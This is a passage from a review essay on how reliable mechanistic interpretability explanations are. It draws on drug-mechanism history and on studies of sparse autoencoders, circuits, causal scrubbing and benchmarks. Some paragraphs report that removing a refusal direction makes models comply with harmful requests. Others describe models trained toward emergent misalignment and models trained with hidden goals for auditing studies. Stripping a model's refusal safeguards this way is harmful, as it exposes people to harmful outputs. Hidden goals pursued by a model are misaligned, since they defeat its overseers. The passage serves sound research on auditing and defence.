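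The version with directions kept near random values did best overall, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. But its directions were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In this 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction worth learning, so a direction could meet that requirement and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

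Raising the requirement to 0.95 lowered the limit on the learned part to about 0.31, but the score for identifying concepts fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the score for editing facts from 0.73 to 0.68. So although the baselines are not a full match, these scores evidently depend very little on whether the autoencoder has found the right directions.

The researchers also made artificial activity from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder captured 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero, found 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9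 per cent of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions. On a real network, TopK had no such advantage over its random baselines.

### Features that change with the autoencoder's size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find basic units by comparing autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They counted a feature in the larger autoencoder as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7.

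People usually say that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were new. That figure probably comes from a July 2024 post by Bussmann and Leask, which gives 35 per cent. In the pair of autoencoders that both works describe in most detail, with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features were new, or 43 per cent. The share depends on a threshold that Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, so the exact figure matters little. Adding the 657 features to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so they contained information it had missed. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart among the 768.

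Making the autoencoder larger creates a different problem. In the blue square example, it could add a "blue square" direction, (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, this direction copies (3, 4) exactly, with a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even though it adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The parts captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these divisions are approximate.

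Small autoencoders miss features, and large ones combine simpler features. Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives a complete list of basic units, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

Features can change even when the autoencoder's size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2. A feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

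Removing the features that came back harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the others, which often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The unstable features together still covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they were not pure noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that such instability is expected if a concept forms a curved surface instead of a single direction. Different sets of features can then describe the same surface equally well, just as two maps can show the same town with differently angled grids.

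Retraining an autoencoder is a useful but limited check on a feature. A "blue square" feature, for example, might return in every run only because the sparsity penalty favours it.

### Features that change behaviour

A feature can be useful without being a basic unit. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers used autoencoder features to steer a model, for example to change how readily it refuses requests. A random network doesn't refuse requests, so these successes can't be explained the same way as the labels.

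Other methods may steer better, however. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark relied on poor labels. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept those that matched best and looked likely to affect the output. These features steered Gemma 2 almost as well as LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, but not as well as asking the model in the prompt. The result shows that some of an autoencoder's features steer well, but because these were selected, it doesn't show that a typical feature does.

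Features can also help people find faults. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features a classifier uses and removes those that should be irrelevant, such as gender when the task is to identify someone's profession. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that misbehaved widely after training on bad answers in a narrow area. They found that a feature associated with toxic characters was more active in these models than before the training. Amplifying it in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature's direction affects the misbehaviour, whether or not another autoencoder would split the feature into smaller parts.

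## What the drug cases and the network cases share, and where they differ

The table compares the main cases so far. Its last column uses the four kinds of failure from the first section. The last two rows are explanations that have survived.

| Explanation | What it predicted correctly | How long it stood | What overturned or narrowed it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics act on fat | How strong most anaesthetics are | Most of the 20th century | A protein without any fat gave the same correlation; mice with one altered receptor resisted two of the drugs | Wrong component |
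| Stomach acid causes ulcers | Reducing acid heals ulcers | From 1910 to the 1980s | Removing a bacterium prevented most relapses | Incomplete |
| Low serotonin causes depression | Drugs that raise serotonin help some patients | Since 1967, still disputed | Studies found no consistent shortage | Unsettled |
| Tumours need MELK, and OTS167 works by blocking it | Silencing the gene slowed cancer cells | More than a decade | Cells without MELK grew normally, and the drug still killed them | Wrong component |
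| Suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives | The drugs suppressed the beats | Until 1989 | A trial counted deaths | Wrong overall mechanism |
| A small network multiplies matrices | Its scores, and which ablations ruin it | Ten months | The neurons' values clustered by coset | Wrong role |
| 26 attention heads supply the right name | Repeating both names causes errors | The outline still stands | Other ablations and stricter tests | Incomplete |
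| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Both appear at the same point in training | About three years | Removing them did little harm if function-vector heads stayed | Wrong overall mechanism |
| Autoencoder features are a network's basic units | Which passages activate a feature | About two years | Autoencoders of other sizes found other features | Wrong component |
| Imatinib works by blocking BCR-ABL | How resistance arises | Since at least 2001 | Nothing so far | None found |
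| Induction heads continue repeated patterns | Copying fails without them | Since 2022 | Nothing so far | None found |

Almost everything in the second column is still true. Anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are stronger, and drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers. People drew the wrong conclusions from these results.

Researchers found problems with the network explanations much sooner than with most of the medical ones. But the network explanations are all less than five years old, so none could have lasted for decades.

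### Results that a rival would also predict

These explanations failed in different ways but mostly for the same reason, which is that they had passed tests a rival explanation would also have passed. Anesthetics would work at the same doses whether they acted on an oily pocket in a protein or on a fatty membrane. An RNA that kills cells through an unintended effect gives the same result as one that kills them by silencing MELK. A network that counts shared cosets produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices.

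If explanations A and B start at even odds, a result with a probability of 0.95 under both leaves the odds unchanged by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising odds in the first section. A result with a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B changes the odds to nine to one in favor of A.

Most real tests fall in between. If a result has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.90 under B, each success favours A slightly, and it takes 41 successes to match that one good test. The successes must also be independent, and the 33 articles on MELK were not, because many used methods with the same flaws.

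*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how easily this can still happen with networks. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect on the answer and set them to zero, which cut the model's preference for the right option by 27 per cent. Doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect also held for reworded questions and for ten new ones.

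The 12 neurons seem to supply a roughly constant signal that the model relies on. They behave almost identically whatever the question, and when Yavuz swapped in their activity from questions about other capitals, the model's preference hardly changed. Many researchers would instead conclude that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals. Setting them to zero does damage under either explanation, but swapping their activity between questions should do damage only if they carry something specific to each question.

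### Rivals nobody has thought of

Comparing explanation A with explanation B is of limited use if neither is right. For example, researchers might allow a 10 per cent chance of this, and the unknown explanation could predict the result as well as A does.

| | Probability before | Probability of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.9 | 75% |
| B | 45% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Something else | 10% | 0.9 | 17% |

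The test has nearly eliminated B but also made "something else" more likely. In practice, nobody can fill in the last row, because nobody can calculate what an unstated explanation predicts. Philosophers call this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

The permutation networks are a good example. Stander's group had strong evidence for cosets over matrices, but neither group had thought of the shared structure that Wu's group later described. Ulcers are a less clear case, because researchers had considered bacteria in the nineteenth century and then given up on them.

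Some experiments can show that an explanation is wrong before anyone has a better one. Sheltzer's team found that the cancer drug OTS964 kills even cells that lack PBK, its supposed target, and only then searched for the real target.

### Several explanations of one network

Several explanations of a neural network may pass the usual tests, even when researchers can examine every part of the network. For example, imagine a network with two inputs, each on or off, that should answer "yes" if exactly one is on. It has four hidden neurons: two "either" neurons that fire when at least one input is on, and two "both" neurons that fire only when both are on. Each active "either" neuron adds one point to the score, each active "both" neuron subtracts two, and the network answers "yes" if the score is above zero.

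A circuit gives the right answers as long as it keeps at least one neuron of each type. Nine of the 16 possible subsets do. Four of those nine have just two neurons, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't narrow the choice to one.

Each of these small circuits can also be interpreted in more than one way. The final step might check that the "either" neuron is on and the "both" neuron is off, or it might check whether the two differ. These interpretations disagree only when "both" is on and "either" is off, which no input can produce.

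The network as a whole also fits more than one algorithm. It might test separately whether at least one input is on and whether both are, or it might count the inputs that are on and check whether the count is one. The hidden neurons have a different pattern of activity for each count, so copying that whole pattern from one run into another changes the answer exactly as we would expect under either algorithm.

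In an earlier study, Méloux and other collaborators found all these kinds of ambiguity in real networks that they had trained on simple tasks and kept small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. Méloux and colleagues add that many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were faithful and as small as possible. They call this lack of a unique explanation non-identifiability, and consider it a deeper problem than noisy measurements because more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

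Larger networks probably have this problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with few connections in common. The proof relies on the huge number of possible circuits. Suppose 30 components each add a whole number of points, up to 30,000, to the score of an answer. They have more than a billion subsets but only about 900,000 possible totals, so on average more than a thousand subsets share each total. Subsets with slightly different totals also produce the same answer if its score is well above those of the alternatives.

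Yavuz looked for such alternatives in three language models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question required two steps, such as identifying the Eiffel Tower's country, France, and then that country's capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as France, above the final one.

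Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference. Neurons outside each group may provide more alternatives. But copying in activity from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

### Different circuits, or different mechanisms?

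Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much this ambiguity would matter to an auditor. European law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit might seem natural to include. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the name circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads.

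Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour came from a widespread circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28 per cent) was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed greatly in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only which layers dominate, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. The search methods therefore find something real, but their results depend heavily on the settings. The study covers one model and one task.

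Circuits that look different may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, found in five Pythia models using common and rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but those connections also helped with common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits preserved at least 99 per cent of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two different rules.

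Mahale considered this possibility too, but found that the name circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than chance. The two studies' results may differ because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a single search method, while Mahale combined many. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, which may be too few to perform the task properly. Either way, researchers have to compare what two circuits do to establish whether they share a mechanism, because a list of connections isn't enough.

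### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Realists about interpretability hold that a network has one true explanation, even if others also fit the evidence so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this explanation is already inside the network, in the computations it performs on its learned representations. By their definition, a faithful explanation must match both the network's answers and its activity at each layer.

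This standard excludes explanations that reach the right answers by the wrong steps, but more than one explanation may remain. In the example with two inputs, an explanation that counts the inputs and one that tests for "either" and "both" fit the hidden neurons' activity equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their view with a version of the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. It holds that a theory that makes successful new predictions is probably close to the truth, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. The theory that anaesthetics act on fat is a difficult case for this argument, because it made successful predictions for decades without being true, and no miracle was needed to explain them. A realist could answer that the theory was right about the site being oily, but knowing that would not have told anyone which molecule to study.

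Other researchers see no need for a single explanation. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one natural set of parts, since biologists describe the same organism at several levels without treating any one as more real. This argument is persuasive when the descriptions are compatible. Counting the inputs and testing for "either" and "both" are arguably two descriptions of one process, but the matrix and coset explanations conflict over what individual neurons do.

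A more practical view is that an explanation is good enough if it helps people do something useful. *Position* replies that success on a test task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if explanations that would fail elsewhere would also fail the test. It gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

Researchers therefore don't need to rule out every rival explanation, as long as the remaining ones lead to the same conclusions for the intended use. An anaesthetist choosing a dose could ignore the dispute over whether anaesthetics act on fat or protein, but a chemist designing a drug to fit its target could not. Safety audits are more like the chemist's problem, because a second circuit might produce the same harmful behaviour.

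### What makes networks easier to study

Studying networks has great advantages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any part as precisely as they like. They compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body.

Drug trials have to compare groups because a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a treatment at once. A researcher can run a network on a sentence, then run it on the same sentence with one attention head switched off, so any difference in the output must come from that head's absence. Cells can adapt to losing a gene before anyone tests them, but a network's weights don't change during an experiment. Researchers can also easily test a method on a network with random weights to see what it finds in a network that hasn't learned anything.

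But complete access has not settled every question. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied an artificial network that models how fruit flies see motion. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's visual system, and researchers can alter each of its 604 classes of connection separately. Dhawan searched each of 50 published copies, which had the same wiring but different trained values, for a small set of cell types that could preserve the response of its motion-detecting cells. The search met its target in only 25 copies, and the sets it found differed.

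Dhawan also removed every class of connection in turn to check a popular shortcut for estimating which ones matter. The experiment replaced the removed signals with an average. When the shortcut used the same kind of replacement, its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the true one. When it used zero instead, the correlation fell to 0.13. Few people could have discovered this in a living fly, where removing each class separately would be extremely difficult.

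### What makes networks harder to study

Cimetidine is the same molecule it was in the 1970s, and human stomachs have hardly changed, so doctors can build on old trials. But AI developers replace their models within months, and each new model has different weights. A circuit that took a year to work out may therefore describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

Some findings probably do carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same time in every run, around step 1,000 of 143,000, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. It is therefore safer to generalize about when such heads form than about where they are. Whole circuits may carry over less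 well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that different model families with about a billion parameters acquire the same ability through different mechanisms, and concludes that it is a mistake to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability.

Nobody can test a language model on every input either. The permutation networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Patients also vary, but they don't usually try to make a drug fail. People do search for unusual prompts that make a model misbehave, so an explanation that holds for ordinary text may fail on the prompts that matter most.

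The most serious difference may be that interpretability lacks a final outcome to check explanations against. Researchers learned that the theory about extra heartbeats was wrong only when they counted deaths. Interpretability researchers mostly measure how faithful a circuit is, how well a label predicts a feature's activity, or how much an intervention changes the model's answer. These are surrogate measures if the aim is to make models safe.

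An equivalent of counting deaths would be to follow models after an audit and record which ones caused harm. But serious failures may be rare, and a developer may withdraw the model before one occurs. Without such a check, a wrong explanation of a network could last a long time, as the fat theory of anaesthesia did.

### How often explanations of networks fail

No one appears to have counted how many published explanations of networks have turned out to be wrong. Neither the cases in the table nor the figures for medical reversals can supply a rate, because neither comes from a random sample.

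The nearest thing to a count of wrong explanations comes from attempts to reproduce research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, used AI agents to rerun and check 30 interpretability projects. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, but AI agents had also carried out 20 of the projects, and people only ten. The standard was also strict, because a project had to pass each check in three separate runs. Most of the failures were practical, such as missing software or code that stopped with an error.

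Such failures may have little to do with whether a mechanism is real. In one project, the original analysis gave a correlation of 0.66 and the repeat gave 0.72, because the original had used only 20 examples, which was not reported. But the circuits from the two runs overlapped. Another project reported strong support for a circuit that scored −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, a conclusion that would have been wrong even if the code had worked.

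Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had AI systems design tests of claims from 16 papers, mostly on interpretability, without seeing the papers. Human experts gave the best system between 83 and 92 per cent on four aspects of its work, including experimental design and use of data. These scores measure how well the system did the research and don't show how many of the 16 claims held up. The pilot audit in *Position* found that about half of 186 claims were worded so that they could be read as stronger than their evidence, but it didn't measure how many were false.

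An experiment can also give a misleading result about whether an explanation is true. Marshall and Warren's first attempts to grow *H. pylori* failed even though their explanation was true, and when Sheltzer's team repeated the original experiment on the kinase PAK4, the result supported an explanation that was false.

To estimate fairly how often explanations of networks turn out wrong, researchers would need to test a random sample of published explanations, each against a serious alternative. This should be easier than in medicine, because anyone can still download many of the models and run them exactly as before.

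## Standards of evidence for claims about mechanisms in networks

Mechanistic explanations that turned out wrong had usually passed some test first, so researchers now argue about which tests should count as evidence. Each proposed standard catches only some errors.

### Naming a rival and testing against it

Researchers who follow this standard name at least one rival explanation, then find a discriminating test and run it.

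*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but Spanish requires one, and a model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron controls this choice, and in the examples used to study it, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Researchers could find out which by testing a sentence about a male plumber, but not by adding more examples of the same kind.

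A test like this could have exposed the problem with the matrix explanation of permutation networks early on. The first group already had the weights and needed only to count the distinct values in each neuron. Most of the effort lies in thinking of a good rival explanation, and the standard does not protect against one that nobody has thought of.

A planned experiment may also fail to separate rival explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) scores plans written by AI agents from 0 to 2. A plan gets 2 if its intervention cleanly distinguishes the hypothesis from nearby alternatives, 1 if it is relevant but leaves important alternatives open, and 0 if it does not test the hypothesis. Setting Yavuz's 12 "capital city" neurons to zero would probably score 1, because the damage is consistent with the neurons either storing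 knowledge or providing a constant signal.

When more than one mechanism fits the evidence, researchers can at least say so. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, considers a question about a mechanism settled only if every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. McCormick's example is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them often helped, so more records of smells and deaths could not have shown whether bad air or germs were the cause. McCormick writes about scientists who use machine learning to study the world, but the same standard applies equally to claims about mechanisms inside a network.

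*Evaluating Explanations* suggests that when several rival explanations survive, we should prefer one that is hard to vary. Small changes to such an explanation make it fit the data worse or make it more complicated. The later lipid theories of anaesthesia do badly by this measure because their supporters could adjust them to fit each new exception.

### Fixing predictions and pass marks in advance

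Before collecting data, researchers can record what their explanation predicts, what score will count as success and what result would refute it. This prevents them from trying many ideas and reporting the one that happened to work. If someone tests 15 false hypotheses, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud set pass marks for 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Bugaud rejected 13 of the hypotheses, then used a mechanism to make blind predictions about 300 newly trained networks. The positive predictions were right 97.8 per cent of the time and identified 92 per cent of the positive cases.

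*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) studies which rules survive a language model's training. The researchers recorded and dated every prediction before they saw the data it concerned. They also listed seven results that would count as outright refutations, and two of these occurred. Because they published the failures, a reader can put more trust in the predictions that succeeded.

A test of an explanation is useful only if a wrong explanation could fail it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four tests for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing components. The explanation passed, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed, because the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Two other tests were also automatic passes. The explanation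 failed the only real test, with an error 1.74 times the permitted amount.

Registering methods and predictions in advance would have settled which kind of ablation and averaging to use for the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, but it would not have shown that these were the right choices. Its drawbacks are small, apart from some loss of freedom to explore. It cannot help, however, when a false explanation makes true predictions. For example, someone who had registered predictions of each new anaesthetic's strength would have been right repeatedly, even though the explanation behind those predictions was false.

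Researchers also need enough tests to measure a score precisely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats an explanation's score as an average over randomly chosen inputs and interventions, and calculates a margin of error for it. If each score lies between 0 and 1, a simple bound puts the true average, with 95 per cent confidence, within

√(3.69 ÷ 2n)

of the measured one, where n is the number of tests. The margin is 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.04 for 1,000. The method also provides wider margins that stay valid when researchers watch the results arrive and stop whenever they like. A precise average can still hide large errors on individual inputs, as it did for the name circuit.

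### Removing the claimed component

If an effect depends on a component, removing the component should weaken the effect. Sheltzer's team used this test on cancer drugs. For networks, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* asks researchers to compare the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random components, and to state which kind of ablation they used as part of the claim.

This standard narrowed the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but only when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and left the function-vector heads in place. Removing components from a network is easy because it takes only another run, but working out which overlapping components to leave in place takes more thought.

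Removing a component from a network can understate or overstate its role. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small made them look almost unimportant because other heads compensated, while removing Yavuz's 12 neurons made them look like a store of facts.

### Predicting where an edit will work

An explanation of where a network stores something should help predict which changes to the network will work. Fact editing is a good test of this. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of "Space Needle" until the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored the activity of one part at a time to see which brought the answer back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. When the team rewrote weights in one of these layers,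 the model gave a new answer, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

If so, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Some layers were much better places to edit than others, but once the researchers knew the layer, the tracing result added almost nothing to their ability to predict success. Even in the most favourable of several variations on the editing task, tracing explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in success beyond what the layer explained.

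Hase and colleagues refuted the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit can change it. Someone can change what radio listeners hear by rewriting the script or by interrupting the broadcast, and similarly, a successful edit to a model does not show where the fact came from. Tracing may still correctly identify which layers carry a fact when the model recalls it.

Later work supports a narrower link between explanation and editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues used an account of the steps in factual recall to identify the components that look up facts about a subject, and edited only those. These edits held up better when the question's format changed, and the old facts were harder to retrain into the model. Editing components chosen mainly for their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, did not give the same benefit. So knowing a component's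 function seems to help with editing more than knowing only that it affects the output.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch studied attention heads that seemed to control whether a model answers truthfully, and searched for the best possible edit at each location. The best edits to randomly chosen heads could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit at the predicted location is therefore weak evidence for localization unless edits elsewhere do worse. Making this comparison requires many more edits, but it would have exposed the problem with Meng's inference.

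Some predictions drawn from mechanistic claims come true. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the claim that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that it did in 13 models. That is good evidence that refusal depends on the direction, though the mechanism may have other parts.

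### Trying other inputs, training runs and models

A researcher can repeat a test on differently worded prompts, on a copy of the network trained from different random starting weights, or on another model. Tests on new prompts showed that GPT-2 Small does not use one fixed set of signals to choose the right name. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which an autoencoder trained on a model's activity during chats learned a feature for refusal that did not generalise to ordinary web text.

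The check has to show that the explanation works in the new network, because a resemblance can mislead. McCann compared copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random starts. By the usual measure of similarity, 98 per cent of autoencoder features had a match in another copy. Yet an autoencoder trained on one copy reproduced another's activity less accurately than always predicting the average would. The networks had apparently learned similar features but expressed them in different coordinates, and rotating one set of coordinates to match the other restored most of the accuracy.

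Repeating an experiment on new prompts costs almost nothing, but few people can afford to train a large model a second time. Repetition also doesn't reveal errors that every repetition shares, as happened with the kinase PAK4. A failure to generalise doesn't refute a claim about one model, so researchers need to say in advance how widely they expect their explanation to apply.

### Causal scrubbing

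Ordinary ablation tests which components matter. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what information each component uses. The researcher states which differences between inputs should matter to each part of the network. The method then replaces each part's activity with its activity on a randomly chosen input that, according to the explanation, is equivalent for that part. If the explanation is right, making all these replacements together should not worsen the network's performance.

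Suppose someone claims that a network judges film reviews using one attention head, which detects the word "excellent". For a review that contains the word, the researcher replaces that head's activity with its activity on another review containing "excellent". Every other head gets its activity from any review at all. The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

(loss from guessing − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss from guessing − normal loss)

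If these losses are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80 per cent. Something missing from the explanation accounts for the remaining 20 per cent. It might be another head, or the first head might also respond to "superb".

The method is good at exposing such omissions. When Redwood's researchers tested the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model, the simplest version preserved well under half of the performance it was meant to explain. They had to add details about what else the heads use. The account was true but incomplete, and a demonstration that the heads copy would not have revealed this.

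Causal scrubbing is much worse at catching explanations that overstate what information a component uses. The more information a component supposedly uses, the fewer inputs count as equivalent, and the fewer replacements the test makes. In the permutation networks, if a researcher claims that a neuron reads the place that a permutation brings to the front, they can swap in any of the other 23 permutations that bring the same place to the front. If they claim that it reads the whole matrix, they have nothing to swap in, because every permutation has a different matrix, so the explanation would pass this part of the test whether or not it was true. The test can also miss errors in different parts of an explanation that cancel out.

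The cost is high, since the researcher needs a precise hypothesis about the whole computation. Compact proofs demand even more.

### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can test the method that produced an explanation, rather than the explanation itself, by building a network whose mechanism they already know and checking whether the method finds it. This complements the check on random networks.

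Miller's team checked three circuit-finding methods on Tracr networks, whose weights are compiled from a program, and all three passed. But compiled weights are unusually tidy, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on a trained network.

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses training to produce networks that have known circuits and weights more like those of ordinary networks. The researchers choose a program and decide which part of the network should carry out each step. During training, they copy one part's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, make the corresponding swap in the program, and adjust the weights until the network and the program give the same answer. They also train the remaining parts to have no effect.

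Among the methods compared, the most accurate were ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, and a faster approximation that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in activity. But McCann found that a simpler gradient method's predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects in three of five small networks. A version that added up the gradients along the path from the average activity to the actual activity predicted the effects almost exactly.

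MIB, the 2025 benchmark, also tests whether methods can find where a network holds a particular quantity, such as the position of a name. Methods that received the right answers during their search did best. Sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to improve on neurons, did no better than neurons.

Other researchers train a model to have a known behaviour but don't specify the mechanism that produces it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. *AuditBench* (2026) extended this idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which an AI agent tried to uncover using various tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools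 for questioning the model from outside.

Tests on networks with planted mechanisms would have shown early on how much to trust a circuit-finding method, and tests on random networks provided a similar check on autoencoder labels. Planted tests cannot confirm any particular explanation of an ordinary model, and they take a lot of work to build. Their results also depend on whether the planted mechanism resembles the ones that training produces. A method that works well on simple programs may work less well on a learned mechanism that nobody would have thought to write.

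### Stating the assumptions

All of these tests rely on assumptions. Activation patching, for example, is unreliable if the patch activates a path that is normally inactive, as Makelov's team found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) examined whether ten well-known papers, including the one on the name circuit, stated such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Eight of the ten fully or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim. The other two studied how such scores go wrong.

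A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how strictly the researchers settled disagreements between the two people who classified each paper.

These audits are weaker than they first appear. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. In the larger audit, the classifiers worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. Abstracts have no sections, so the count of zero does not show that the full papers lacked them. The two classifiers agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how well papers disclosed their assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the samples cannot show how common the problem is, and they rely mainly on the argument that causal claims need assumptions.

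Their proposed rule asks authors to do the following:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test the core assumptions, or say what finding would count against them.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Under this rule, the name circuit paper would have had to state its assumptions that the circuit contains every path that matters and that patching does not activate idle paths. Readers could then have questioned the second assumption before Makelov's team did. But Wang and colleagues had tested the first assumption and reported that their circuit did not fully satisfy it, so they met part of the standard without a special section.

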